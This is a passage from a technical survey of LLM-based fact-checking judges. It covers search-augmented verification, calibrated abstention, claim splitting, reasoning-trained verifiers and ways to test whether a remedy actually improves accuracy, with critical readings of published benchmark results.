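Later systems keep the basic plan but search less or read more. *ElementCheck* (2026) and Zheng and colleagues describe four of them:

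- **VeriScore** (2024) only extracts claims that someone could verify, so it doesn't waste searches on opinions.
- **FIRE** (2025) decides after each search whether it can give a verdict or needs another query.
- **VeriFastScore** (2025) searches once per sentence. A fine-tuned Llama model with 8 billion parameters then extracts and judges all the claims in roughly one pass.
- **FaStFact** (2025) skips the search when the model is already confident. When it does search, it reads longer pieces of the documents, because snippets often leave out the relevant sentence.

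Zheng and colleagues trained a single model, EAVer, to manage the whole process. It lists the claims in an answer, groups those about the same person or thing, and rates its confidence in each one. If it is highly confident about every claim in a group, it judges them from memory. Otherwise, it runs a search for the group and writes a short memo of the findings, which it can reuse for later claims. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the 1,447 training examples after being given the correct labels.

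The table shows their results on FaStFact-Bench, a set of human-labelled claims. The search counts are averages over this set and a second set.

| Judge | Searches per answer | Macro-F1 | Unsupported claims accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | None | 54.3 | 89.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | None | 70.7 | 61.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | None | 72.2 | 42.1% |
| SAFE | 106.9 | 62.1 | 65.6% |
| FIRE | 37.7 | 69.3 | 48.1% |
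| VeriFastScore | 15.6 | 65.0 | 36.3% |
| EAVer, built on Qwen3-8B | 3.1 | 74.1 | 35.9% |

SAFE ran on GPT-4.1 here and made a hundred searches per answer, yet it scored almost nine points below GPT-4.1 with a plain prompt and no search. Searching may not explain the gap, because the two scores cover partly different claims. Each system had to extract the claims itself, and the score only includes those worded closely enough to a claim on the human list. SAFE's claims matched that list less often.

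On the second set, SAFE scored two points above GPT-4.1 alone. That figure may be wrong, because the published scores for SAFE and FIRE on that set differ by at most 0.01 in every column, which looks like a copying error.

EAVer did best and used far fewer searches, but it still accepted more than a third of the unsupported claims. It also had training that the plain Qwen3-8B lacked, so the 20-point gap between them doesn't measure what search adds. One comparison suggests that the number of searches matters little. When Zheng and colleagues removed the confidence check, searches rose from 4.1 to 7.7 per answer and macro-F1 fell by about two points.

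### Reading documents instead of snippets

Snippets work worst on research reports, where the support for a claim may be spread over a whole paper. The judge in *DeepFact*, DeepFact-Eval, first reads the full report to interpret the claim in context. It then writes several different queries, has a model summarise each document it finds, and uses follow-up questions to get details that the summaries left out. If the evidence is still insufficient and budget remains, it starts another round.

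Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues tested it on 621 claims from 15 reports. They publish accuracy, precision and recall, from which one can work out the approximate error rates in the last two columns:

| Judge | Accuracy | Cost per claim | Supported claims rejected | Unsupported claims accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE, GPT-4.1 | 55.9% | Negligible | 59% | 20% |
| FIRE, GPT-4.1 | 58.5% | Negligible | 42% | 41% |
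| GPT-Researcher, GPT-4.1 | 69.1% | $0.18 | 1% | 78% |
| DeepFact-Eval, GPT-4.1 | 83.4% | $1.16 | 12% | 23% |
| DeepFact-Eval, GPT-4.1, ten claims at a time | 76.3% | $0.21 | 11% | 43% |
| DeepFact-Eval, GPT-5 | 87.2% | Not given | 8% | 20% |

About 61% of the claims are supported, so a judge that accepted everything would have beaten SAFE, which mostly erred by rejecting supported claims. When a snippet-based judge finds nothing useful, it tends to answer "unsupported", although a failed search is weak evidence against a claim. GPT-Researcher, a general research tool that the team turned into a judge, makes the opposite error and often accepts a document as support because it is on the right topic.

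DeepFact-Eval's lead is probably somewhat inflated, because it helped produce the labels it was scored against. Experts labelled the claims first, then reviewed the cases where an AI judge disagreed with them and changed the label if the judge's argument was better. Two of the three judges in those rounds were versions of DeepFact-Eval. The reviews improved the labels, since the experts' accuracy on hidden test claims rose from 60.8% to 90.9%. But errors that DeepFact-Eval shares with the experts would have stayed in the labels, and these count in its favour. This bias is unlikely to explain its 27-point lead over SAFE.

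### Search-enabled graders in system cards

AI companies also use judges that can search to measure how often their own models make things up. In OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a safety report published with the model, a grader with web access looks for factual errors in answers to typical ChatGPT requests. People checked claims the grader had extracted and agreed with it on 75% of them. OpenAI reviewed the disagreements and reports that the grader tended to catch more real errors than the people did, but gives no figures.

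Chance alone could produce agreement this high. If the grader and the people had each marked a random 90% of the claims as correct, they would have agreed on about 82% of all claims.

OpenAI used its o3 model in a simpler version of SAFE to grade answers to two public sets of questions. One call to o3 listed the factual claims in an answer that were relevant to the question. In further calls, o3 took ten claims at a time, with the question and full answer for context, browsed the web, and marked each claim true, false or unsure. This browsing step replaced SAFE's separate steps for rewriting claims and writing queries. GPT-5's thinking version made less than a fifth as many errors as o3 by this measure. Because o3 was also the grader, any bias towards its own output would have made GPT-5's lead look smaller.

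OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) tests the new model on conversations in which users had flagged a factual error by an earlier model. It measures how often the new model makes any error and how often it repeats the flagged one. Its hallucination section doesn't state whether the grader searches the web. A grader may not need to search to spot a repeated error, because the user has already pointed it out, though users can be wrong. To find new errors, the grader must already have the relevant facts or look them up.

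### Search compared with better instructions

Besides the code tools discussed in the section on numbers, Findeis and colleagues built a search tool for their judge. It follows SAFE's steps but skips the relevance check, because a false statement counts against an answer even when it is off topic.

To test it, they had GPT-4o-mini write two long factual answers to each question and then planted errors in one of them. The judge had to pick the other. These are the shares of pairs on which GPT-4o chose correctly:

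| GPT-4o judge | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| Simple prompt | 63% | 81% |
| ArenaHard prompt | 78% | 80% |

The simple prompt just asks which answer is better. The ArenaHard prompt, also used in the mathematics tests, gives fuller instructions and has GPT-4o write its own answer first.

The two rows effectively compare one searching judge, at about 80%, with two judges that don't search, at 63% and 78%. Findeis and colleagues ran the search steps once and used the same results in both rows. They fell back on the original prompt only in the small share of cases where no tool seemed useful, so the 81% and the 80% come from almost the same set of verdicts. Search appears very effective in the first row and nearly useless in the second almost entirely because the scores in the left column differ.

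Better instructions alone thus accounted for 15 of the 18 points. GPT-4o evidently had most of the facts it needed but did not use them with the simple prompt. Writing its own answer first probably helped because it gave GPT-4o something to compare the planted errors with. This is worth trying before paying for search, since it takes one longer reply instead of dozens of calls.

However, the test favoured judging from memory, because the answers were written by a smaller model from the same company and mostly contained things that GPT-4o was also likely to know. Instructions can't make a judge recall an event that happened after its training, and search would presumably matter much more for claims about recent or obscure subjects.

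The task was also hard for people. Three annotators called 18% of the pairs a tie and chose the unaltered answer in 76.8% of the rest. Some of the "correct" answers may also have contained GPT-4o-mini's own errors, which would limit how high any judge could score.

### Judge, search or abstain

If a judge knows many of the facts already, it makes sense to search only when it is unsure. Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, add a third option, which is to give no verdict and leave the case to a person. Their judge decides whether a short answer to a factual question is correct:

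1. It judges from memory. If its uncertainty is at or below a first threshold, the verdict stands.
2. Otherwise, it searches for the question, reads the top three results and judges again. If its uncertainty is now at or below a second threshold, the new verdict stands.
3. Otherwise, it abstains.

The uncertainty comes from the probability *p* that the model gives to the word "True" when it writes its verdict:

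U = −*p* log *p* − (1 − *p*) log(1 − *p*)

With natural logarithms, this is 0.69 when the model is evenly split and 0.06 when *p* is 0.99 or 0.01. The operator needs access to these probabilities, which some commercial models don't provide.

A confident judge can still be wrong, so the operator has to set the thresholds from data. The operator runs the judge on cases with known answers, with and without search, and tries many pairs of thresholds. After counting the accepted verdicts and the errors among them for each pair, the operator picks the pair that accepts the most verdicts while keeping the error rate under a chosen limit, such as 10%.

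The error rate in the sample isn't a safe guide, because a judge can be lucky. Badshah and colleagues therefore use the Clopper–Pearson bound, which two statisticians published in 1934. Suppose *w* of *m* accepted verdicts are wrong. The bound is the error rate *R* at which a judge would have only a small chance δ, usually 5%, of making *w* errors or fewer:

Σ C(*m*, *i*) × *R*ⁱ × (1 − *R*)ᵐ⁻ⁱ = δ, summed over *i* from 0 to *w*

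Here C(*m*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose which *i* of the *m* verdicts are wrong. If there are no errors, only the first term remains:

(1 − *R*)ᵐ = δ, so *R* = 1 − δ^(1/*m*)

With 59 accepted verdicts and no errors, *R* is 1 − 0.05^(1/59), or 4.95%, so the operator can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below about 5%. One error among the 59 raises the bound to 7.8%, and the operator would need 93 verdicts with only one error to bring it back below 5%.

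The limit covers all accepted verdicts together. If 1,000 accepted verdicts include 50 errors, the error rate is 5%. But if only 100 of those verdicts are "supported" and all 50 errors are among them, half of the "supported" verdicts are wrong. An operator who mainly worries about unsupported claims being judged "supported" should calculate the limit for "supported" verdicts alone.

### How many verdicts survive

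Badshah and colleagues tested four small judges on two models' answers to four sets of questions. The average error rate stayed at or below the limit in all 32 combinations. The table shows the share of cases that received a verdict when Qwen3-8B judged its own answers. TriviaQA contains trivia questions, and HotpotQA questions require combining several facts.

| Questions | 20% limit, memory only | 20% limit, with search | 10% limit, with search | 5% limit, with search |
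|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 59% | 100% | 63% | 12% |
| PopQA | 3% | 100% | 87% | 0% |
| Natural Questions | 7% | 82% | 2% | 0% |
| HotpotQA | 5% | 74% | 4% | 0% |

Search helps greatly at a 20% error limit. But one wrong verdict in five is a lot, and on TriviaQA and PopQA a judge that always searched would have met this limit without abstaining, since its error rates were 16% and 12%. At a 5% limit, the best of the 32 combinations gave a verdict on only 21% of cases, and most gave a verdict on almost none. These judges have at most 14 billion parameters, and a stronger one would probably do better.

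Search explains only part of the jump from memory to search. Badshah and colleagues also ran the second step with the prompt for search results but left the results blank. On HotpotQA at the 20% limit, memory alone gave a verdict on 5% of cases, the blank version on 57%, and real search on 74%. Most of the gain there therefore came from the second prompt rather than from search results. They write that versions without search reached at most 7%, which does not match their table. At the 10% limit, the blank version did slightly better than real search, with verdicts on 9% of cases compared with 4%.

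A possible reason is that the memory prompt made the judge too trusting, particularly as it was checking its own answers. When it judged from memory on PopQA, it was right only 44% of the time, worse than a coin toss. Asking for search results that aren't there may have made it more sceptical. As with the test by Findeis and colleagues, measuring what search contributes requires comparing it with an equally good prompt without search.

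### What the error limit depends on

The bound holds only if the new cases and the calibration cases are independent draws from the same population. An operator who sets thresholds on trivia questions can't rely on those thresholds for medical claims. Badshah and colleagues warn that a new task, a new judge or a new model writing the answers requires fresh calibration.

Search results also change over time. When they repeated their searches for TriviaQA and HotpotQA about three months later, on average fewer than half of the top three pages were the same. The old thresholds still kept the error rate under the limit, and the share of cases with a verdict changed by at most six percentage points. This is encouraging, but the correct answers to old trivia questions rarely change, and thresholds for claims about current events could go out of date much faster.

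The bound also applies only to a pair of thresholds chosen in advance, but the system tries many pairs and keeps the best, which may look good partly by chance. A strict correction for this cut the share of HotpotQA cases with a verdict from 74% to 30%, and of Natural Questions cases from 82% to 5%. Badshah and colleagues think the correction is far too harsh, since neighbouring thresholds accept nearly the same cases. They are probably right, but the higher figures are supported only by their test results, not by the formal guarantee. An operator can avoid the problem by choosing the thresholds on one set of labelled cases and calculating the bound on another.

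Calibration also needs many labels; the main results used 1,000 labeled cases. With 200, the share of HotpotQA cases that received a verdict at the 20% limit fell from 74% to 55%. Another model, Qwen2.5-7B, produced the labels by comparing each answer with a reference, so strictly speaking the limit applies to disagreement with that model.

A judge that decides whether a given source supports a claim could use the same two thresholds, with a stronger model instead of a web search as the second step. An abstention means only that the judge couldn't decide, so it should be kept separate from "not enough evidence", which is a verdict about the evidence.

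### How searches go wrong

A search can fail because the query is too broad. Zheng and colleagues found that EAVer was right on 85% of the claims where its confidence was high and 80% of those where it was low, but only 67% of those in between. They suggest that low-confidence claims often contain rare names or technical terms, which make queries precise, while claims in the middle lead to broad queries that return many loosely related pages. For example, a search about Einstein's Nobel Prize finds pages that mention both 1921, the year of the prize, and 1922, when he received it, and the judge can easily pick the wrong year.

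Search results are sometimes on topic but lack the fact the judge needs. Searching made Qwen3-8B more uncertain in 14% to 29% of cases, depending on the questions, which Badshah and colleagues attribute to partly relevant snippets and conflicting sources. Even with the right snippet, a judge may answer "false" because the wording doesn't match exactly, and more searching won't fix that.

Outdated pages are harder to notice. One question in Badshah and colleagues' data asks which North African country's flag is just green. The model answered Chad, and the judge, working from memory, agreed. After a search, the judge rejected the answer because the results pointed to Libya. Badshah and colleagues present this as a success, but Libya is also wrong, because it replaced its plain green flag in 2011. The top search result described the old flag in the past tense, and the other two were a Facebook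 post about the flags of Ireland and the Ivory Coast and a Reddit comment about the colour green in Islam. If the model had answered "Libya", the judge would probably have accepted it and been marked correct, because the reference answer was also outdated.

A query that repeats a claim also tends to find pages that repeat it. These may include the article the claim came from, sites that copied the article, and text that another language model wrote with the same error. Three such pages look like independent sources but provide only one piece of evidence. The tool of Findeis and colleagues has no separate check for copies and leaves the judge to interpret the results. None of these experiments measures how often copies mislead a judge.

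Searching for the question without the proposed answer, as Badshah and colleagues do, can reduce the risk. In one example, the judge had accepted from memory the wrong answer that Steve Carell voices Jack Kahuna Laguna, a character in the cartoon *SpongeBob SquarePants*. A search for who voices the character returned three pages that name Johnny Depp. A search for "Steve Carell voices Jack Kahuna Laguna" would be more likely to find pages about Carell. If a claim comes without a question, the judge can write one that leaves out the detail in doubt.

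A few other precautions follow from these failures, although no experiment here tests them together. The operator can block the page that the claim came from, and have the judge note the date of each page and whether several pages share one origin. If a claim describes a particular time, the judge should look for evidence about that time. The system should also save the queries and the text of the results, because a repeated search may return different pages. Without these records, nobody can later tell whether the search missed the evidence or the judge misread it.

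## Overlooked details and faulty inference

In the error counts for larger models, most mistakes occurred when the judge had the right passage but missed a detail or drew an inference that the evidence doesn't justify. A calculator or an extra fact rarely helps with these mistakes. Researchers have instead tried splitting claims into parts, having the judge reason before giving a verdict, and training it on harder examples. Training has produced the best results so far, although some of the largest reported gains look doubtful on closer reading.

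### How judges misread evidence they have

Some judges check only part of a claim. Rao and Callison-Burch give an example in which the claim says that thermodynamics provides the laws of energy conservation, mass conservation and chemical equilibrium, but the document covers only energy conservation. A judge that stops after finding the passage on energy will accept the whole claim.

Others infer too much. In the earlier example of the party leader who "fell out of favor with the regime", GPT-3.5 inferred that the leader was a traitor. Traitors usually fall out of favour, but people also fall out of favour for many other reasons.

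Shared words can also mislead a judge. In an example from *SAFE* (Kwon, Yoon and Hwang, 2026), a model had to work out which country Lake Eden is in. One passage describes Eden, a place in New York State, and another puts Lake Eden in Alberta, Canada. The model wrote that, according to the first passage, Lake Eden is in New York. It then checked this step and found no error.

Finally, a judge may fail to combine facts from different sentences. Rao and Callison-Burch give the example of a claim that customers find a restaurant's food subpar. One reviewer in the document calls the food "horrible" and another criticises the broth. The judge has to combine the reviews and decide whether a few complaints are enough to support the claim.

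The earlier breakdown by Li and colleagues shows why one instruction can't fix all of these errors. Among GPT-3.5's "fine-grained information" errors, most false acceptances came from missed details of the claim (43%) or unjustified inferences (41%). Most false rejections came from missed or misread details of the evidence (46%) or a failure to make a necessary inference or summary (39%). Listing the claim's parts might help with missed details of the claim, but errors about details of the evidence require a closer reading of the evidence. The two inference errors call for opposite advice, because a warning against reading too much into the evidence will also discourage necessary inferences. This may be why the stricter and more relaxed prompts Li and colleagues tried mostly exchanged one type of error for the other.

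An operator can easily test whether a judge depends on surface wording by rewording claims without changing their meaning. Mamta and Cocarascu (2025), in *FACTEVAL*, made 16 kinds of small change to claims about Wikipedia articles, such as replacing "did not" with "didn't", writing "23" as "twenty-three" or adding a typing error. They found the judges "brittle to small input changes". They tested only BERT, an older and much smaller language model, and three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, so larger judges may be less brittle.

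### Splitting a claim into parts

If a judge overlooks parts of a claim, an obvious remedy is to have it judge each part separately. *VeriTrail* gives the example "Company X acquired two startups in 2020 as part of its expansion into healthcare", which splits into two:

1. Company X acquired two startups in 2020.
2. These acquisitions were part of its expansion into healthcare.

The second part makes no sense without the first. A careless split might replace it with "Company X expanded into healthcare", which stands alone but loses the link between the two parts. If the company bought two games studios in 2020 and also opened a clinic, the evidence would support both parts but not the original claim. *VeriTrail* avoids this by keeping the parts as context and never judging them directly.

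Splitting a claim into separate facts can also lead a judge to confuse two people. Kwon and colleagues found a benchmark question about where the painter of a certain allegory died, with "Mantua" as the answer. The painter was Lorenzo Costa the Elder, but the passage that mentions Mantua is about Lorenzo Costa the Younger. A judge that received the two facts separately, each about "Lorenzo Costa", could easily accept both.

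Even a perfect split makes a judge stricter if every part has to pass. Suppose a judge accepts 95% of supported parts and 30% of unsupported ones, and its errors are independent. It accepts a fully supported claim with four parts only

0.95⁴ = 81%

of the time. If one of the four parts is unsupported, it accepts the claim 0.30 × 0.95³ = 26% of the time. Compared with a judge that has the same 95% and 30% rates on whole claims, false rejections rise from 5% to 19% while false acceptances fall only from 30% to 26%. Splitting therefore has to make each decision a good deal easier to be worthwhile.

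Experiments have had mixed results. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) cites several earlier studies in which the benefit varied with the length of the text and the strength of the judge. Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, looked for the reason. They took 399 complex rumours from Twitter, each with news articles from within two days of the event, and had GPT-3.5 split them into 1,169 parts. People labelled each part and marked the sentences that justified the label. Qwen3-14B then decided whether each rumour was true or false, leaving out those that were still unverified:

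| What Qwen3-14B received | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| The whole claim and the articles | 56.4 |
| Parts with human labels, all the articles repeated for each part | 58.7 |
| Parts with human labels, each with its own sentences | 62.7 |
| Parts without labels, all the articles repeated | 58.1 |
| Parts without labels, each with its own sentences | 54.9 |
| Parts with Qwen's own labels, all the articles repeated | 43.4 |
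| Parts with Qwen's own labels, each with its own sentences | 59.6 |

Akhter and colleagues conclude that splitting helps when each part comes with its own evidence and a reliable label. But the best score, 62.7, came from telling Qwen whether each part was true, which a judge in real use would have to work out itself. When Qwen used its own labels and the full articles, it scored 13 points lower than without splitting. This comparison is rough because the results with Qwen's own labels come from a smaller test set, but the drop is large enough to take seriously.

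Splitting also did not help on two other datasets, where the parts had neither labels nor their own sentences. Macro-F1 fell from 75.5 to 68.8 on one set of fact-checked claims and barely changed on a small set about COVID-19.

### Quoting evidence for each part

A related idea is to make the judge quote a sentence for each part of the claim before deciding. The closest test of this is the row in which each part has its own sentences but no label, though people, not the judge, chose those sentences. Compared with judging the whole claim, macro-F1 fell slightly and balanced accuracy rose from 60.7% to 62.2%, so finding the right sentences was evidently not Qwen's main difficulty on these claims.

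Quoting should help more when a judge invents support, as ChatGPT did when it claimed to see Andrew Ng's name in a list of authors. A program can check whether a quotation appears in the source, but not whether it is about the right thing. The model that misplaced Lake Eden, for example, cited a real passage. A judge that must quote something for every part may also pick the closest sentence when no support exists, so the instructions should allow it to answer "none". The benefit was modest in the experiment by Kumar and colleagues described earlier, where having to cite a numbered sentence for each error reduced false alarms by about a seventh.

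### Reasoning before the verdict

A judge that writes out its reasoning has a chance to check each detail and combine facts. As shown earlier, much of the effect on GPT-4 was to make it stricter. Telling very small models to reason can make them less accurate. In *ThinknCheck*, Rao, Han and Callison-Burch (2026) found that this instruction lowered the balanced accuracy of a 1-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 from 55.7% to 51.4%.

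Rao and colleagues then trained the same model on about 24,000 explanations written by GPT-4o-mini, so that it learned to explain briefly before deciding. This raised its balanced accuracy to 78.1%. A version trained on the same claims with only the verdicts reached 57.5%, and they attribute the 20.6-point gap to reasoning.

The gap is probably too large. The 770-million-parameter MiniCheck is smaller and also writes no reasoning, yet it scored 74.7% on an earlier version of the same benchmark. A model trained on thousands of verdicts should do much better than 57.5%, so something may have gone wrong in training the version without reasoning. That version scored 21.7% on scientific claims from SciFact, where giving every claim the same answer would have scored 50%. They also report exactly 50.0% on SciFact for the 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck, which is strange because Seo and colleagues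 found a macro-F1 of about 90 for that model on a small sample of SciFact.

Rao and colleagues also compared explanations of different lengths and found that accuracy was highest at medium length. The judge tended to accept too much with very short explanations, often because of shared words, and to reject too much with very long ones. Harder claims lead to longer explanations, so these results don't show that limiting the length would help.

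Rewarding correct verdicts in training, without showing the model good explanations, lowered the original model's score to 52.6% and that of the model already trained on explanations to 74.2%. The model had learned to accept claims that reuse phrases from the document. This is predictable if such matching earns a reward on most training claims.

Larger models trained to reason have an advantage, but it isn't concentrated on the hardest claims. Seo and colleagues tested two open models and versions of them trained on the output of DeepSeek's R1. AggreFact here means their eleven more ordinary datasets, and claims in Hover require facts from several Wikipedia articles. The macro-F1 scores come from the appendix table that breaks down results by source:

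| Judge, without worked examples | AggreFact | CoverBench | Hover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 77.7 | 72.2 | 78.1 |
| The same, trained to reason | 81.7 | 78.5 | 80.4 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 81.8 | 76.3 | 78.8 |
| The same, trained to reason | 84.3 | 77.0 | 79.0 |

Both models gained more on AggreFact than on Hover, where combining facts matters most. Llama gained 6.3 points on CoverBench, but Qwen gained less than one.

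### Training on claims that need several documents

Small judges fall furthest behind on claims that require several steps. In the same appendix table, the 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck is only 4 points behind o1 with worked examples on AggreFact, but 11 points behind on Hover and more than 18 behind on CoverBench. Seo and colleagues tried to close this gap by training a judge called ClearCheck on artificial claims. They used Llama 3.1 405B to build them:

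1. Take a Wikipedia article, such as the one on computers, and extract a fact: "Computers can execute programs."
2. Ask a question about that fact: "What is a computer program?"
3. Retrieve another article and answer the question from it.
4. Repeat this to collect a chain of facts, each with its supporting documents.
5. Write a claim that combines the facts.

Removing some of the documents or changing a detail of the claim produced an unsupported version. A judge that checks only whether the claim and the documents share words and subjects will often misjudge these versions, because most of the material still matches.

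They trained Llama 3.1 8B on 25,200 of these claims together with 57,000 existing entailment problems. For each claim it learned to produce both a direct verdict and a verdict preceded by reasoning. The comparison model saw only the entailment problems. The main text's table of results by dataset group gives these macro-F1 scores:

| Training data | AggreFact | SciFact | CoverBench | Hover | Overall |
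|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment problems only | 80.8 | 86.5 | 58.5 | 75.6 | 81.1 |
| ClearCheck, with the artificial claims | 81.1 | 87.5 | 66.0 | 81.0 | 83.8 |

The gains are 7.5 points on CoverBench and 5.4 on Hover, with almost no change on AggreFact. The paper reports the first two as relative increases of 12.8% and 7.1%.

The exact sizes of the gains are uncertain because the appendix gives ClearCheck different scores from the main text: 67.9 to 69.0 on CoverBench and 83.9 to 84.3 on Hover, depending on whether it reasons first. The appendix figures look more reliable because, weighted by the number of claims, they average close to the overall score of 83.8, while the main text's figures average about 79. But the appendix breakdown doesn't include the comparison model, so the gains can only be calculated from the main text.

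When Seo and colleagues trained a model on the artificial claims but taught it to give verdicts without reasoning, it scored 80.9 overall, no better than the model trained without those claims. The artificial claims helped only when the model also learned to write out its reasoning. ClearCheck, which was trained this way, scored 83.8 whether or not it wrote out its reasoning before the verdict. An operator could therefore train the judge on explanations and then run it without them, which is cheaper, though explanations make errors easier to find.

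ClearCheck remains well behind o1 on CoverBench. Its training documents were Wikipedia articles, while many CoverBench claims depend on tables or structured data, so training on examples in those formats might help more.

### Checking each step of the reasoning

Kwon and colleagues check the reasoning while a model is still producing it. They call their method SAFE, but it has no connection with the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator in the previous section. It helps a model answer questions that require several passages:

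1. The model writes one step, which must either take a single fact from one passage or draw a conclusion from earlier steps.
2. A second model, the checker, looks for faults such as an unsupported fact, a skipped link or a wrong inference.
3. If it finds one, it explains the fault and suggests a correction, and the model tries again, up to three times.

The checker is a version of Qwen3-8B trained on about 11,500 reasoning steps, many with errors planted in them. Kwon and colleagues tested it on 3,000 questions with five models of 4 to 14 billion parameters. Average accuracy was 76.7% with no checking and 85.6% with the checker. When the models checked their own steps, accuracy fell to 75.2%, so having a judge check its own reasoning may be worse than not checking it at all.

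The gain was smaller with stronger models. Accuracy rose from 86.7% to 90.0% for GPT-5.4 mini and from 85.0% to 88.0% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Each model answered only 300 questions, so each rise amounts to about ten questions and could be partly due to chance.

All of these figures measure the model's answers, not the checker's verdicts. Besides judging, the checker tells the model what to do next, and this advice seems to matter most. With Llama 3.1 8B, advice without explanations of faults gave 85.4%, the same as both together, while explanations without advice gave 77.9%. Nearly two thirds of the faults the checker found were steps that repeated something or went off topic, which have little to do with support. The experiment is still a good reason to try a separate checker on a judge's reasoning, but nobody has yet shown that this makes support verdicts more accurate.

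### What a high score means

Judging by benchmark scores, newer models have not obviously solved these problems. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (Do Rosario and Atef, 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on 495 claims from LLM-AggreFact, the benchmark that supplied Seo and colleagues' eleven ordinary datasets. GPT-6 Astra's balanced accuracy averaged 73.8% across the datasets. Rao and colleagues cite 75.3% for GPT-4 on the benchmark's full test set.

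Judges may have improved since GPT-4 in ways that Do Rosario and Atef's tests would not show. They used the original labels, and on these eleven datasets cleaning the labels alone raised o1's macro-F1 from 77.3 to 85.4. They also told GPT-6 Astra not to write reasoning. At the low effort setting, it used no hidden reasoning on 407 of the 495 claims. The high setting raised the score by only 0.3 points, but even then the model typically used just 21 tokens of reasoning. How well it judges when allowed to reason at length remains untested.

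GPT-6 Astra accepted 28 of the 198 unsupported claims (14%) and rejected about 79 of the 297 supported ones (27%), a number calculated from the other published figures. With a prompt that told it to reject a claim if any important part was missing or overstated, it mostly erred by rejecting too much, whereas GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 mostly erred by accepting too much. "Check every detail" is probably the wrong advice for a judge that already rejects too many supported claims.

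Do Rosario and Atef also tested Jev, a commercial model that returns only a label and a probability. Its score of 73.3% was statistically indistinguishable from GPT-6 Astra's, though it accepted 23% of the unsupported claims. The two models may have tied because few of the claims require much reasoning.

Rao and Callison-Burch's study of nine datasets supports the same conclusion. They had GPT-4o-mini explain its verdicts on 30,400 claims, kept the roughly 24,100 explanations whose verdict matched the dataset's label, and read 1,000 of them to identify six kinds of reasoning. Finding a passage that matches the claim was by far the most common. Combining facts was much rarer overall, although about half the claims in one set of CNN news summaries required it. Checking a sequence of steps accounted for at most about 0.9% of any dataset.

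These figures probably understate how much reasoning the datasets require, because Rao and Callison-Burch discarded every claim on which GPT-4o-mini disagreed with the label, and those likely include many of the hardest. Their tally also lists 27,988 cases of matching, which is more than the total number of explanations. The general pattern is plausible, but the exact shares are not reliable.

If most claims in a test need only matching, the overall score is a poor measure of inference. Suppose 90% of the claims are of this kind. A judge that gets 90% of them right and guesses on the rest scores 86%. A second judge that gets 88% of them right and 80% of the rest scores 87.2%. The second judge is far better at combining facts, but its overall score is only 1.2 points higher. An operator can see this difference by marking whether one sentence is enough to settle each test claim and scoring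 the two groups separately.

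## Testing whether a remedy works

Many of the remedies described so far seemed plausible but achieved little, or reduced one kind of error while adding another. An operator can often discover such problems before building a remedy by manually giving the judge what the remedy would provide.

### Giving the judge the answer

Suppose the error count includes 40 numerical errors, and the operator is considering giving the judge a calculator. For each error, the operator writes the sentence a perfect calculator would return, such as "100°C equals 212°F". The sentence gives only the result, because adding "so the claim is supported" would reveal the verdict. The operator then runs the judge three times on each claim: once with nothing added, once with the calculator sentence, and once with an irrelevant sentence of the same length, such as "100 km equals 62 miles".

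The unchanged run is necessary because the operator chose these claims because their verdicts were wrong. A judge whose verdicts vary between runs will get some of them right on a second try, whatever the prompt contains. If 6 of the 40 verdicts are correct in the unchanged run, 8 with the irrelevant sentence and 26 with the sentence giving the calculation, the calculation accounts for about 18 corrections (26 minus 8).

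If supplying the right sentence doesn't change the verdicts, a tool that delivers the same sentence won't help either. A judge that still rejects the boiling-point claim is probably requiring the document to state "100°C", and needs a clearer label definition. If the verdicts do change, a real tool may still do worse than the test suggests, because the judge has to call it correctly and give it the right figures.

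The same test works for a missing premise ("The Red Devils are Manchester United") or a rule on rounding. It should also include false versions of the claims, because a judge that accepts "water boils at 90°C" when given the same conversion is accepting any claim that comes with a calculation.

No study covered here ran exactly this test, but Kumar and colleagues came close when they compared judges with and without the source. The judge found 60.7% of the marked errors without a source, 92.3% with the right source, and 76.1% with a source from a different question. Irrelevant text thus produced about half of the apparent gain, because the judge flagged more overall and caught some real errors by chance.

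Besides testing the blank search results described earlier, Badshah and colleagues asked their judge to check its own first verdict. On HotpotQA with a 20% error limit, the self-check raised the share of cases with a verdict only from 5% to 7%. Because a second look helped so little, the much larger gain with blank results must have come mostly from the new prompt.

### The most a remedy can gain

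A remedy can't correct more errors than its target causes, and it may spoil verdicts that were right:

net gain = (errors × share with this cause × share of those fixed) − (correct verdicts × share spoiled)

Suppose a model judges 1,000 claims and gets 120 wrong. If 7.3% of those errors are numerical, as in the count by Seo and colleagues, a perfect calculator would correct about nine and raise accuracy from 88.0% to 88.9%. But if the new setup also makes 1% of the 880 correct verdicts wrong, the roughly nine new errors cancel the gain.

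Given the confidence interval for that share, the true limit could be anywhere from 4 to 19 errors. Applying other published shares to the same 120 errors gives very different limits:

| Cause | Share of errors | Most it could correct | Spoiled verdicts that cancel the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical errors, four large models (Seo and colleagues) | 7.3% | 9 | 1.0% |
| Misread task or labels, GPT-4 (Yue and colleagues) | 22.2% | 27 | 3.0% |
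| Arithmetic, small judge on school mathematics (Rao and Callison-Burch) | 43.2% | 52 | 5.9% |
| Demanding exact wording, five judges on scientific claims (Daghighfarsoodeh and colleagues) | 55.3% | 66 | 7.5% |

A calculator is therefore hard to justify for a large model that judges everyday claims, but could be well worth adding to a small model that judges arithmetic. The operator can also limit the damage by using the calculator only on claims where it might help. If 150 of the 1,000 claims involve calculation and the judge already gets 141 of them right, making 1% of those verdicts wrong adds one or two errors, instead of the nine added by using the calculator on every claim.

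### Comparing two judges on the same claims

Suppose the operator adds a calculator and runs the old and new judges on the same 1,000 labelled claims:

| | New judge right | New judge wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old judge right | 878 | 2 |
| Old judge wrong | 9 | 111 |

Accuracy rises from 88.0% to 88.7%. To decide whether this could be luck, the operator can ignore the 989 claims on which both judges were right or both were wrong. If the calculator made no difference, each of the other 11 claims would be equally likely to favour either judge, like the toss of a coin. McNemar's test gives the chance that 11 tosses would split at least as unevenly as 9 to 2:

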